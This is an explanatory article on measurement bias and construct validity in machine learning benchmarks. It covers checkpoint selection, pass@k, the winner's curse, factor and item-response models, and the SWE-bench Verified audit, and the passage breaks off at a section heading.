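# Measurement bias in machine learning evaluation: what benchmarks measure and where reported gains come from

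## What is measurement bias in a claim of machine learning progress?

In machine learning evaluation, measurement bias is error that shifts a score, or the difference between two scores, in one direction and does not average out when the test is repeated. Claims of progress usually rest on such a difference. A researcher runs a new method and an older or simpler system, the baseline, on the same benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The difference between their scores is the gain, reported in percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 53% is a gain of 3 points. A gain can mean that the method is better, but it can also appear because someone kept the best of many results, because the two systems ran under different conditions, or because the tasks require something other than the ability in the benchmark's name.

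Benchmarks took their present form in the 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had funded AI projects that delivered far less than they promised, and it wanted a way to tell whether later projects were making progress. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the agency switched to narrow problems with public data and graded each model on data its builders had not seen. The textbook chapter *Datasets* quotes the linguist Kenneth Church as saying that researchers who at first resisted two tests a year were soon testing themselves hourly. Frequent testing speeds up the work, but it also gives researchers many scores to choose from.

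### Training, selection and testing

A model is a program whose output depends on a large set of numbers, called its parameters. A training algorithm sets the parameters by repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring the error and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. The researcher must choose the hyperparameters before training starts. These are settings that the algorithm does not learn, such as the size of each adjustment and the length of the run. Training also involves chance, since the parameters usually start from random values and the examples arrive in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, and two runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models.

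Training software usually saves intermediate copies of the model, called checkpoints. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) trained language models on mathematics and common-sense questions and saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, which produced 10 to 31 per run. In the median run, the best checkpoint scored 3.5 points above the worst. The choice of which checkpoint to keep can therefore change the reported score by a few points.

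Researchers divide their data into three parts. They train on the training data, compare hyperparameters and checkpoints on the validation data, and use the test data only at the end, for the score they publish. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe this as the usual order and warn against using the test data earlier, because the score would then no longer represent performance on unseen examples. The names of the three parts matter less than how researchers use them. Items whose scores are used to choose a checkpoint, setting, prompt or system form a selection set. Items used neither in training nor in making such choices form a held-out set. A researcher who keeps the checkpoint with the highest test score has used the test data as a selection set and has no held-out set left.

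*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) followed the clean procedure. It compared six versions of its model on 150 development items, fixed the choice, and only then ran the final evaluation on 945 items. Many papers do not state their rule for making this choice. According to *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), most papers on reinforcement learning with problems whose answers a program can check leave it unspecified.

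Language models add another complication, because they usually pick their words partly at random. The same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts; pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy. Making exactly k attempts per problem gives an unsteady estimate, so the researchers behind *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) made 200 attempts per problem and calculated pass@k from the number of correct ones. With n attempts, of which c are correct, the formula for one problem, as *CodeForge-MA* (2026) writes it out, is

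pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn from the n, are all wrong. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right on every problem. Its pass@1 is 20%, and its pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. A paper that set the second figure against a baseline's pass@1 would show a gain of 58 points with no change in the model.

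### Bias and noise

The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement science, defines measurement bias as the "estimate of a systematic measurement error". A systematic error stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement, while a random error varies unpredictably and is generally taken to average zero over many repetitions. Bias is then the average result over infinitely many repetitions minus the true value, and noise is what makes single results scatter around that average.

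Noise alone can produce a false ranking. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) used saved answers to competition mathematics problems to compare pairs of models that had both scored at least 171 out of 180 on the first half of the answers and differed by a single correct one. The second half reversed the order in 8 of 32 cases. More answers would settle which model ranks higher, but they would not correct the scores of a team that always reports its highest-scoring checkpoint. If the team repeated the whole procedure with a hundred seeds, the scores would still tend to be too high, and so their average would be too high as well.

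The noise from a limited number of test items is easy to calculate. If a model has a true accuracy p and the test has n independent items, the standard deviation of its score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. At 50% accuracy on 500 items, that is 2.2 percentage points. Two models tested on the same items share part of this noise, so the difference between their scores can vary less than either score does. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the formula matched the scatter they observed on three classification tasks. Across five tasks, they also varied other sources of noise one at a time, with 200 seeds each. Resampling the data changed scores the most. Random starting values usually contributed less than half as much variance, and the hyperparameter search contributed about as much as the starting values. The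 total variation was about as large as the typical published improvement on the same tasks.

Unbiased error estimates can still favour the wrong model. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, compared two simple ways of predicting Californian house prices, a linear regression and a decision tree. They estimated the error of each by cross-validation, which means training on all the examples but one, testing on that one, and repeating this for every example. Averaged over 50,000 repetitions, the estimates were almost exactly right, and the decision tree was far better. But in 75.3% of the repetitions, the estimates favoured the linear regression.

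In fairness research, "measurement bias" arises when recorded features or labels are poor stand-ins for the quantity of interest. Suresh and Guttag list it as one of six sources of harm. For example, police data record arrests, and a model that learns to predict arrests may predict crime poorly and unevenly. In a claim of progress, the fault lies in the comparison between systems rather than in what the data record about people. Suresh and Guttag also use "selection bias" for a sample that does not match the population, whereas in benchmark comparisons it means the upward error in a result's score when someone chose that result because it scored highest, also known as the winner's curse.

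### Model, algorithm and pipeline

Whether a score is too high depends on what it is meant to measure. In *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, Dietterich (1998) used two imaginary products to distinguish finished models from the algorithms that produce them. A company that sells an instrument for classifying blood cells puts one finished model into it and wants to know how often that model is right. If a company instead sells a mail program that learns to filter each user's junk mail, the program trains a new model for every customer, so the company needs to know how well the learning algorithm does on average.

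Bouthillier and colleagues also consider the complete pipeline, which takes in data, searches for good hyperparameters, trains a model with them, and returns a single model. A rule for choosing checkpoints is also part of the pipeline because it affects which model is returned.

The evidence a claim needs depends on whether it is about a finished model, an algorithm or a pipeline. For a finished model, one run on enough held-out items is sufficient. For an algorithm, the researcher has to train several times, with different seeds and preferably different training data. McNemar's test, a standard test that compares two models by counting the items that only one of them got wrong, uses a single training run of each algorithm. Dietterich points out that it therefore does not measure how much the result would change with another run. For a pipeline, the researcher also has to repeat the search,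 which takes a lot of compute. Bouthillier and colleagues note that most researchers can do only a few training runs, and that people often accept a handful of starting values as enough.

A claim of progress also includes the conditions of the test. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) writes a score as a function of the method, the benchmark, the evaluation protocol, the selection and tuning procedure, and the resources allowed. Two papers can name the same method and benchmark but differ in the other three. The US standards agency NIST, in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider set is more uncertain, so two models may differ clearly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider set.

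### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An old training algorithm's final checkpoint scores 50.0% on a test, and a new algorithm's final checkpoint scores 50.5%. To exclude noise, suppose each of these two checkpoints would get exactly the same score on any other set of similar items. The new algorithm's developers run all its checkpoints on the test items and report the best one, which scores 53.5%, instead of the final one. On fresh items that nobody used for choosing, the best checkpoint scores 51.0%. The paper compares 53.5% with 50.0% and reports a gain of 3.5 points.

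| Part of the gain | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithm | new final checkpoint minus old final checkpoint: 50.5 − 50.0 | 0.5 |
| Useful selection | chosen checkpoint on fresh items minus new final checkpoint: 51.0 − 50.5 | 0.5 |
| Selection bias | chosen checkpoint on test items minus the same checkpoint on fresh items: 53.5 − 51.0 | 2.5 |
| Reported gain | 53.5 − 50.0 | 3.5 |

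The half point from useful selection is a real gain for anyone who uses the chosen checkpoint. It should not be credited to the new algorithm, because the old algorithm's checkpoints were not selected in the same way. The 2.5 points of selection bias benefit nobody, because the highest-scoring checkpoint was often lucky on those particular items, and that luck does not carry over to others.

The improvement the team can claim depends on whether it is describing its model, its algorithm or its pipeline. The finished model is 1.0 point better than the old one. The algorithm is 0.5 points better, if runs with other seeds confirm the result. The pipeline, which includes choosing a checkpoint, is 1.0 point better than one that always keeps the last checkpoint. The comparison does not support a claim of a 3.5-point improvement for any of them.

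Suppose the old algorithm's team had also picked its best checkpoint on the test items, raising its score by the same 3.0 points. The new algorithm would then score 53.5 and the old one 53.0. Both scores would be too high, but the 0.5-point gain would correctly measure the algorithm's improvement. Equal treatment can therefore remove a bias from a gain while leaving it in the scores. In practice, the biases rarely cancel exactly. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, taking each benchmark's best checkpoint instead of one at a fixed training budget added an average of 1.98 points to the baselines and 1.71 to the new methods, which slightly favoured the baselines. Those increases combine the benefit of finding a better checkpoint with selection bias, and only testing on fresh items could separate the two.

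### Internal and external validity

*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 survey papers from computer vision, language processing, recommender systems, reinforcement learning and other areas, and found much the same failures in benchmark comparisons in each. It divided them into failures of internal and external validity, terms borrowed from evaluation theory. Internal validity concerns whether a comparison within one benchmark is sound, and external validity concerns whether progress on that benchmark carries over to other problems.

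Weak baselines are a frequent internal failure. In the recommender system re-tests that Liao and colleagues cite, a well-tuned version of an old method, matrix factorization, outperformed all the newer ones. Differences in code can distort a comparison as much. Proximal Policy Optimization, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm, had several code refinements that its predecessor lacked. The new algorithm did better than the old one when both had the refinements or neither did, but adding the refinements improved results more than switching algorithms did. The larger part of the gain credited to the algorithm therefore came from the refinements. Differences in scoring can also affect a comparison. Different settings of BLEU, an automatic score for translations, changed results by up to 1.8 points, at a time when 0.14 points separated the top two systems on one translation dataset.

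Liao and colleagues also list the repeated use of one test set as an internal danger. However, they found evidence that ten years of reuse had produced little or no overfitting, meaning success that holds only for the particular test items, on several popular benchmarks and in more than 100 public competitions. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe a similar result for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When researchers rebuilt its test set from scratch, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same, and the drop was smaller for the more accurate recent models. If overfitting to the old test items had been increasing, the drop should have been larger for the recent models.

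This is a serious argument against dismissing all benchmark progress, but it does not show that the team's claim in the worked example is sound. Most of the studies concern classification, as Liao and colleagues note, and many used large test sets. The handwriting benchmark MNIST has 10,000 test images, whereas the two years of competition problems in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* total 60. A ranking of models many points apart can also stay the same despite an error large enough to account for a half-point gain.

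External failures can remain even when an evaluation has no internal faults. Liao and colleagues describe models trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-ray images. Many of the positive images showed a chest drain, a treatment for the condition, and the models had learned to detect the drain. Without those images, performance fell by more than 20% on the cases that mattered to doctors. A fair comparison between two such models could still be poor evidence of their ability to diagnose the condition. Part of this problem is now discussed as construct validity, the degree to which a score supports conclusions about the ability the benchmark was meant to measure.

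Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that broader conclusions from a score need more assumptions. Even the narrowest conclusion, that a model will do as well on new data of the same kind, normally requires enough test data, drawn independently from one source and independent of the model. Using the test items to choose a checkpoint makes the model depend on the test data, which undermines even this conclusion. Concluding that a method will help on other benchmarks requires results from other benchmarks, and these were scarce. Liao and colleagues drew a random sample of 103 benchmark papers from 2016 to 2021 and found that more than 65% had tested on three datasets or fewer.

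## When does a benchmark measure the ability it is named after?

A team can compare two systems fairly, on fresh items, and still be wrong about what improved. If a model's score on a mathematics benchmark rises by 3 points, the model has become better at answering its questions. Whether the model has also become better at mathematical reasoning depends on the benchmark's construct validity, which is how well it measures the ability, or "construct", it is named after.

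The idea of construct validity comes from psychology. Psychologists can't measure openness to experience directly, as they can height, so they infer such traits from people's answers to many questions. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out how to justify that inference in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes the core of their proposal as two patterns in the correlations between tests. Scores on tests of the same trait should correlate with each other (convergent validity) and correlate less with scores on tests of other traits (discriminant validity).

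### Kinds of validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language models and divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a widely used mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one.

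Face validity means that a test looks like a plausible measure of its construct. GSM8K has it, because solving a word problem in several steps looks like reasoning. Content validity means that the tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school competition that students take without a calculator. Its questions are written with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark made from them leaves out calculation with large numbers.

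Convergent validity requires that models that do better than average on MATH, a set of competition problems, also tend to do better than average on FrontierMath, a much harder set. Discriminant validity fails if MATH scores correlate with FrontierMath scores no more closely than with scores on a history quiz. In that case, the scores are evidence of a general ability to do well on benchmarks, but do not show a separate mathematical ability. A benchmark has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside result that people already accept. For a benchmark of medical licensing questions, that result might be the accuracy of a model's advice in real consultations. Psychologists call this predictive validity when the outside result comes after the test.

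A benchmark can fail by leaving out part of the ability it is meant to measure, as the AIME questions do, or by requiring something outside that ability. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that irrelevant requirements are hard to detect because they can raise scores as well as lower them. GSM8K's creators attribute its difficulty partly to reading comprehension, so a model can score higher just by reading better. Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics questions, but are more doubtful of its use as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

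The earliest organised criticism was of benchmarks that researchers treated as measures of general ability. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and co-authors made this criticism in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). As Freiesleben and Zezulka summarise the argument, a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task. It is easy to say which images belong in a test of reading handwritten digits, but nobody can list everything that belongs to general language understanding, so nobody can check whether a sample of tasks covers it. On this view, no collection of language tasks, including the popular SuperGLUE, can measure general language understanding.

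### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark papers supply evidence of validity. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them further to 522. A team of 29 experts read those, kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and recorded how each one handled definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

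Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of the definitions contested. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the phenomenon combined several abilities. Another problem was sampling, since 12.3% took items only from data that was easy to obtain. The share that did so for at least some items is either 27.0% or 39.3%, because the review's recommendations give 27.0% as the total, while its results section adds 27.0% to the 12.3%. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined range of tasks, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured its construct. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of most of these papers cannot tell a small gain from noise.

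The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers each read a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also counts statements in the papers, which are only indirect evidence of what the benchmarks measure. A paper can define its construct well but score it badly, or produce a useful test without defining the construct.

### Separating the abilities behind a score

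Once many models have taken many benchmarks, researchers can look for convergent and discriminant validity in the scores themselves. The simplest tool is the latent factor model, which Kearns writes as

x = Lf + e

In the equation x = Lf + e, each benchmark score is a weighted sum of abilities plus error. Here x is the list of one model's scores on p benchmarks, f is a shorter list of k unobserved abilities, called factors, and e is the error. L is a table of weights, called loadings, with one row per benchmark and one column per factor. Fitting the equation finds the weights that best reproduce the pattern of scores across all the models. If two benchmarks both measure mathematics, both should have clearly positive weights on the same factor, and a history benchmark should have a smaller weight on that factor.

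In an exploratory model, the procedure estimates every weight freely and the researcher names the factors afterwards. In a confirmatory model, the researcher sets some weights to zero beforehand, for example the weight of the history benchmark on the mathematics factor. The data can then contradict the researcher's hypothesis.

Kearns reviews two earlier attempts to identify the abilities behind benchmark scores. Burnell and colleagues (2023) fitted an exploratory factor model to the scores of 29 language models on 34 tasks and named three factors: language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. The fit fell below the usual standard in social science, as they had expected with so few language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024) used a theory of human intelligence to try to assign benchmarks to separate abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. They could not find an acceptable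 factor model that kept these abilities separate. The one that did fit, using scores from 591 language models, had a general factor behind every benchmark that accounted for 65.6% of the variance in scores. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73. When correlations are uniformly this high, it is easy to show that a benchmark correlates with others meant to measure the same ability (convergent validity), but hard to show that it measures something different from benchmarks of other abilities (discriminant validity).

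Kearns argues that these factors partly reflect model size. Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, and people have no equivalent of a parameter count. A factor model that leaves out size therefore attributes the effect of size to an ability. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the parameter count. In Ilić and Gignac's data, however, size explained only 25% of the variation in the general factor. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, which also includes training data and computation, but this result is consistent with a general ability that reflects more than size.

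Computer scientists have approached the problem from the other side. Ruan and colleagues (2024) compressed seven benchmark scores for 77 models into three numbers per model, and used them to predict scores on other tasks:

b ≈ σ(β·s + α)

In this formula, b is the predicted score, s is the list of three numbers, β and α are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Within a family of models, s increases linearly with the logarithm of training computation. The predictions worked well, but the compression doesn't account for measurement error, so the quirks of the seven benchmarks become part of the supposed abilities.

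Kearns's structured capabilities model combines the two approaches. Size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, with an error term at the last step. Kearns fitted it to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public table of scores for open models. It did better than the latent factor model on fit indices that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor that had tracked size disappeared. It also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the method of Ruan and colleagues. Kearns acknowledges that all such models remain limited because statistical factors describe a population, and the population of language models changes quickly and consists largely of the models that companies chose to release.

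Item response theory, another method from psychological testing, works with single questions instead of whole benchmarks. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P(correct) = σ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and d is how easy it is. The multidimensional version gives each model several abilities and each question a separate a for each of them. Take an invented safety question with a weight of 1.5 on reasoning, 0.2 on safety, and d = 0. A model with reasoning 1 and safety 0 passes with a probability of 82%, while a model with reasoning 0 and safety 1 passes with a probability of 55%. A benchmark made of such questions would rank the less safe model first.

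*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) estimates one ability per benchmark and then looks for factors across eight benchmarks. This works if each question draws on only one ability. A question about harm that also rewards truthfulness would mix two abilities and could distort the factors, so the study also fits an unrestricted multidimensional model as a check.

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies the multidimensional version to 100 open models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Ai2 did not assign benchmarks to abilities. Two dimensions emerged every time it repeated the analysis, and Ai2 named them general reasoning and safety. The table gives the correlation of some benchmark scores with each dimension. The jailbreak benchmarks, which test whether a model refuses harmful requests disguised to get past its safeguards, correlate at about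 −0.9 with safety. The direction of a dimension is arbitrary in models of this kind, so only the strength of the correlation matters here.

| Benchmark | Intended construct | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | reasoning | 0.97 | −0.21 |
| MATH | reasoning | 0.70 | −0.41 |
| WildJailbreak | safety | 0.14 | −0.90 |
| XSTest | safety | 0.46 | −0.53 |
| BBQ | safety (social bias) | 0.85 | −0.06 |
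| WMDP | safety (dangerous knowledge) | −0.89 | 0.21 |

BBQ is the clearest mismatch between a benchmark's name and what it measures. Its questions test for stereotypes (one describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi), but answering them also requires keeping track of who did what. A model's score may therefore rise because it reasons better, even if its bias has not changed. WMDP tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and counts missing knowledge or a refusal as the desired result, so more capable models do worse on it.

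The two dimensions depend on Ai2's choice of benchmarks, ten for safety and six for reasoning. The reasoning group includes IFEval, which tests instruction following, so the analysis cannot show whether that ability is separate from reasoning. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) objects more generally that researchers doing exploratory analyses like this one interpret the dimensions after finding them, so the data cannot refute their interpretations. For MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it instead uses a confirmatory model with weights that follow the designers' grouping of the questions. BenchMIRT's result for BBQ is still informative, because Ai2 compared it with a purpose that BBQ's designers had stated beforehand.

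### The case of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, seemed to avoid most of these problems because it used real work. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives this issue and the code as it stood before the issue was resolved, and must change the code to resolve it. The change passes if it satisfies two sets of automatic tests that the model does not see, one checking that the issue is resolved and the other that everything else still works.

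The programmers who had fixed each problem also wrote its tests, which often required details that the problem report did not mention. In one case, a user reported that a setting in the library scikit-learn had no effect. The tests required a warning message with the exact wording that the programmers had agreed on in a discussion the model could not see. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of the problems. Three developers rated each problem, and a single serious objection excluded it. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening removed 68.3% in all, and OpenAI chose 500 of the remaining problems for SWE-bench Verified.

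The same model, GPT-4o, scored 16% on the original version and 33.2% on the new one. Some of the increase could have come from a larger share of easy problems. But scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the developers had removed impossible ones.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other companies to do the same. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

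- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required particular details of implementation. One solution had to contain a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the description.
- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests checked the repair of three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

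A strong model had failed most of the 138 problems, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If all the others were sound, a model whose solutions did not meet the hidden requirements would score at most about 84%, only 3 points above the best score at the time.

Contamination, the presence of test items in training data, pushed scores up. OpenAI had warned in 2024 that contamination was likely because the problems and their solutions were public. In 2026, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about each problem, with up to 15 rounds of prompting. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify,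 and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced it.

The faulty tests gave contaminated models a larger advantage. A capable programmer fails a test that requires an unstated name, while a model that remembers the original fix can pass it, so a higher score partly measures memory. The 31 nearly impossible problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the six-month rise. However, OpenAI does not report how many of them earlier models had solved, or estimate how much of any gain came from contamination. Its figures therefore do not show that memory caused the rise, and do not fully support its statement that improvements "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software development. The research group Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but runs its own evaluations on 484 of the problems.

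### Are rankings enough?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts most of the criticism of benchmarks but still defends them. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt argues that their main scientific product is the ranking of models, because rankings, unlike scores, carry over between datasets. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, as on ImageNet. Researchers also built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet.

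This answers the objection that an inaccurate score must be useless. It is less helpful for judging a typical claim of progress, which is that a new method slightly beats its closest rival. Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Among the 13 best models on one version of the new test, nine moved by one place and the rest kept their rank, so the overall order held even though close neighbours often changed order. Freiesleben and Zezulka report a similar problem in a competition to predict teenagers' life outcomes from survey data. When researchers resampled the test data, the winner for predicting school grades changed more than half the time.

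A stable ranking can also reflect the wrong ability. BBQ could rank models in the same order on every new set of questions and still rank them mainly by reasoning. Language-model scores have a strong general factor, so better models tend to come first on almost any benchmark, which makes agreement between rankings even weaker evidence about a particular ability. A ranking may therefore be a good guide to which model is better overall, but not to whether a new training method improved mathematics. Ai2 found that the plain average score was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by their expected success on further questions from the same benchmarks.

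Hardt extends the defence to current language models only with conditions. Developers train them on different and often unknown data, so a worse model may rank higher because it had more practice on similar tasks. In his essay, Hardt proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before the test. Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem, because adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can change the order of the leading ones. In Quanta Magazine's profile *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026), Hardt describes benchmarks as fundamentally broken but fixable.

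Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University thinks that critics and defenders are often talking about different uses of a score. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* compares a benchmark that guides research to a compass. Such a benchmark can be useful if it points towards better models, even when its scores are too high or too low. If a benchmark is used to certify that a system is ready for use, the level of the score must be meaningful. Errors in the two uses also harm different people. Developers who follow a misleading benchmark lose time on a training run, whereas users suffer if someone releases an unready system because of its score.

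Companies cited SWE-bench Verified as a sign of progress, and OpenAI also used it to track whether its models were approaching a risk threshold for acting autonomously. Contamination is the greater danger for a claim of progress because it can raise scores without any improvement in ability, while faulty tests matter more for a risk threshold because they can make a capable model look harmless.

Koyejo accepts a benchmark as a compass, a guide to which model is better, only if there is evidence that its ranking survives the relevant disturbances. The ImageNet evidence covers only a fresh, harder test of the same kind, not contamination or differences in how much models were trained on the task. Published gains also often include a size, such as "three points better", and a correct ranking does not guarantee that the size is correct. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when experts relabelled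 ImageNet pictures to allow several correct labels each, the ranking largely held but the gains between models shrank.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's principle that broader conclusions need more assumptions also separates the claims that depend on construct validity from those that do not. The claim that one model makes fewer errors than another on data of the same kind needs no theory of the ability involved. A claim about image classification in general also needs a task, a dataset and a metric that represent image classification. A claim about a hidden capability such as reasoning needs more again, including a theory of what that capability is and how it relates to others. They doubt that anyone yet has such a theory for language models. Their scheme can be applied to a higher score on SWE-bench Verified:

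| Conclusion | What it needs | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes more of these 500 problems | a correctly run test | none |
| It would pass more new problems of the same kind | enough problems, independent of the model | contamination |
| It would also rank higher on other coding benchmarks | results from those benchmarks | different amounts of practice |
| It is better at software engineering | representative problems, and tests that accept any correct solution | faulty tests, and only 12 projects in one language |
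| It is ready to work unsupervised | all of the above, and a rule that weighs the cost of its errors | no evidence about those costs |

Many papers on training methods could make claims only about new problems of the same kind as those in the benchmark. They would still need held-out test items, but they would avoid the hardest questions about what ability the benchmark measures.

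## How does choosing the best result inflate the reported gain?

A test score is an unreliable estimate of accuracy on new problems, even problems of the same kind, if the researcher used the test items to decide which result to report. Suppose a researcher writes four prompts for one language model, scores each on the same test and publishes the highest score. If the four prompts are equally good, choosing among them doesn't improve accuracy, but the highest score will usually be above the model's true accuracy because of selection bias.

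### The best of several equal candidates

Take K candidates, which could be prompts, checkpoints, settings or whole systems, and suppose that they all have the same true accuracy p. Each measured score is p plus an error. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation e, the score of candidate k is

score_k = p + e·Z_k

where Z_k is a random number from the standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Since p and e are the same for every candidate, the winner is the one with the largest Z. On average, its score is too high by

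selection bias = e·κ_K

where κ_K (kappa) is the expected maximum of K standard normal numbers. It is 0 for one candidate, because there is no choice to make, 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

On 100 items at 50% accuracy, the standard error e is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The best of four equally good candidates therefore scores about 5 points above its true accuracy on average, and the best of sixteen about 9 points above. On fresh items, the winner's score would average 50%. If the baseline had only one attempt, its score is right on average, so the reported gain is too high by the full 5 or 9 points.

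Adding candidates increases the bias slowly. Going from 16 to 100 candidates raises κ only from 1.77 to 2.51. Adding test items reduces the bias faster, since quadrupling their number halves e.

### Candidates tested on the same items

Researchers normally test all their candidates on the same items, so the errors are not independent. If the test happens to contain many easy items, all the scores rise together. This shared error makes every score less certain, but only errors that differ between candidates can change which one wins. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) expresses this by replacing e with √(V(1 − λ)), where V is the variance of a score's total error and λ is the share of that variance common to all the candidates.

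The remaining noise depends on how often the candidates disagree. If two equally accurate candidates differ on a share d of n items, with one right and the other wrong, the noise specific to each candidate is √(d/(2n)). Two unrelated candidates at 50% accuracy disagree on half the items, so with 100 items the noise is again 5 points. Two similar prompts might disagree on only a tenth of the items, which reduces it to 2.2 points. The table shows the resulting bias in percentage points.

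| Candidates (K) | κ | Bias if they disagree on 50% of items | Bias if they disagree on 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 8.8 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 | 5.6 |

Real candidates also differ in quality. A formula by Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, covers this case. They measure each candidate's gain over the current version of a system on the same items:

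measured gain_k = Δ_k + c + η_k

Here Δ_k is the candidate's true gain, and s is the standard deviation of these true gains across candidates. The error c is the same for all the candidates, partly because they are all compared with the same current version. The error η_k is specific to one candidate and has standard deviation e_η. The measured gain of the best-scoring candidate then exceeds its true gain by an average of

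overstatement = (1 − h²)·σ·κ_K + E[c]

where σ² = s² + e_η² and h² = s²/σ². In words, σ is the spread of the measured gains among the candidates, and h² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in quality. E[c] is the average shared error, which is zero if the items are fresh.

If the candidates are equally good, s and h² are both zero and the formula reduces to e_η·κ_K. Suppose instead that there are four candidates and s and e_η are both 5 points. The best-scoring candidate will score about 7.3 points above the average, and h² is one half, so half of that lead is real and the rest is luck.

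The formula assumes normal distributions and a fresh selection set. If the researcher had already used the same items to choose the current version, that version's score would also contain some luck, and the formula would no longer hold. The formula also describes the best-scoring candidate before anyone decides whether to accept it. A rule that accepts only positive results adds its own bias, even with a single candidate. Hu and Tang give the example of a change that lowers true accuracy by one standard deviation of the noise. If that standard deviation is 5 points, the change would still appear to help about 16% of the time, and in those cases it would show an average gain of 2.6 points.

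### The optimizer's curse

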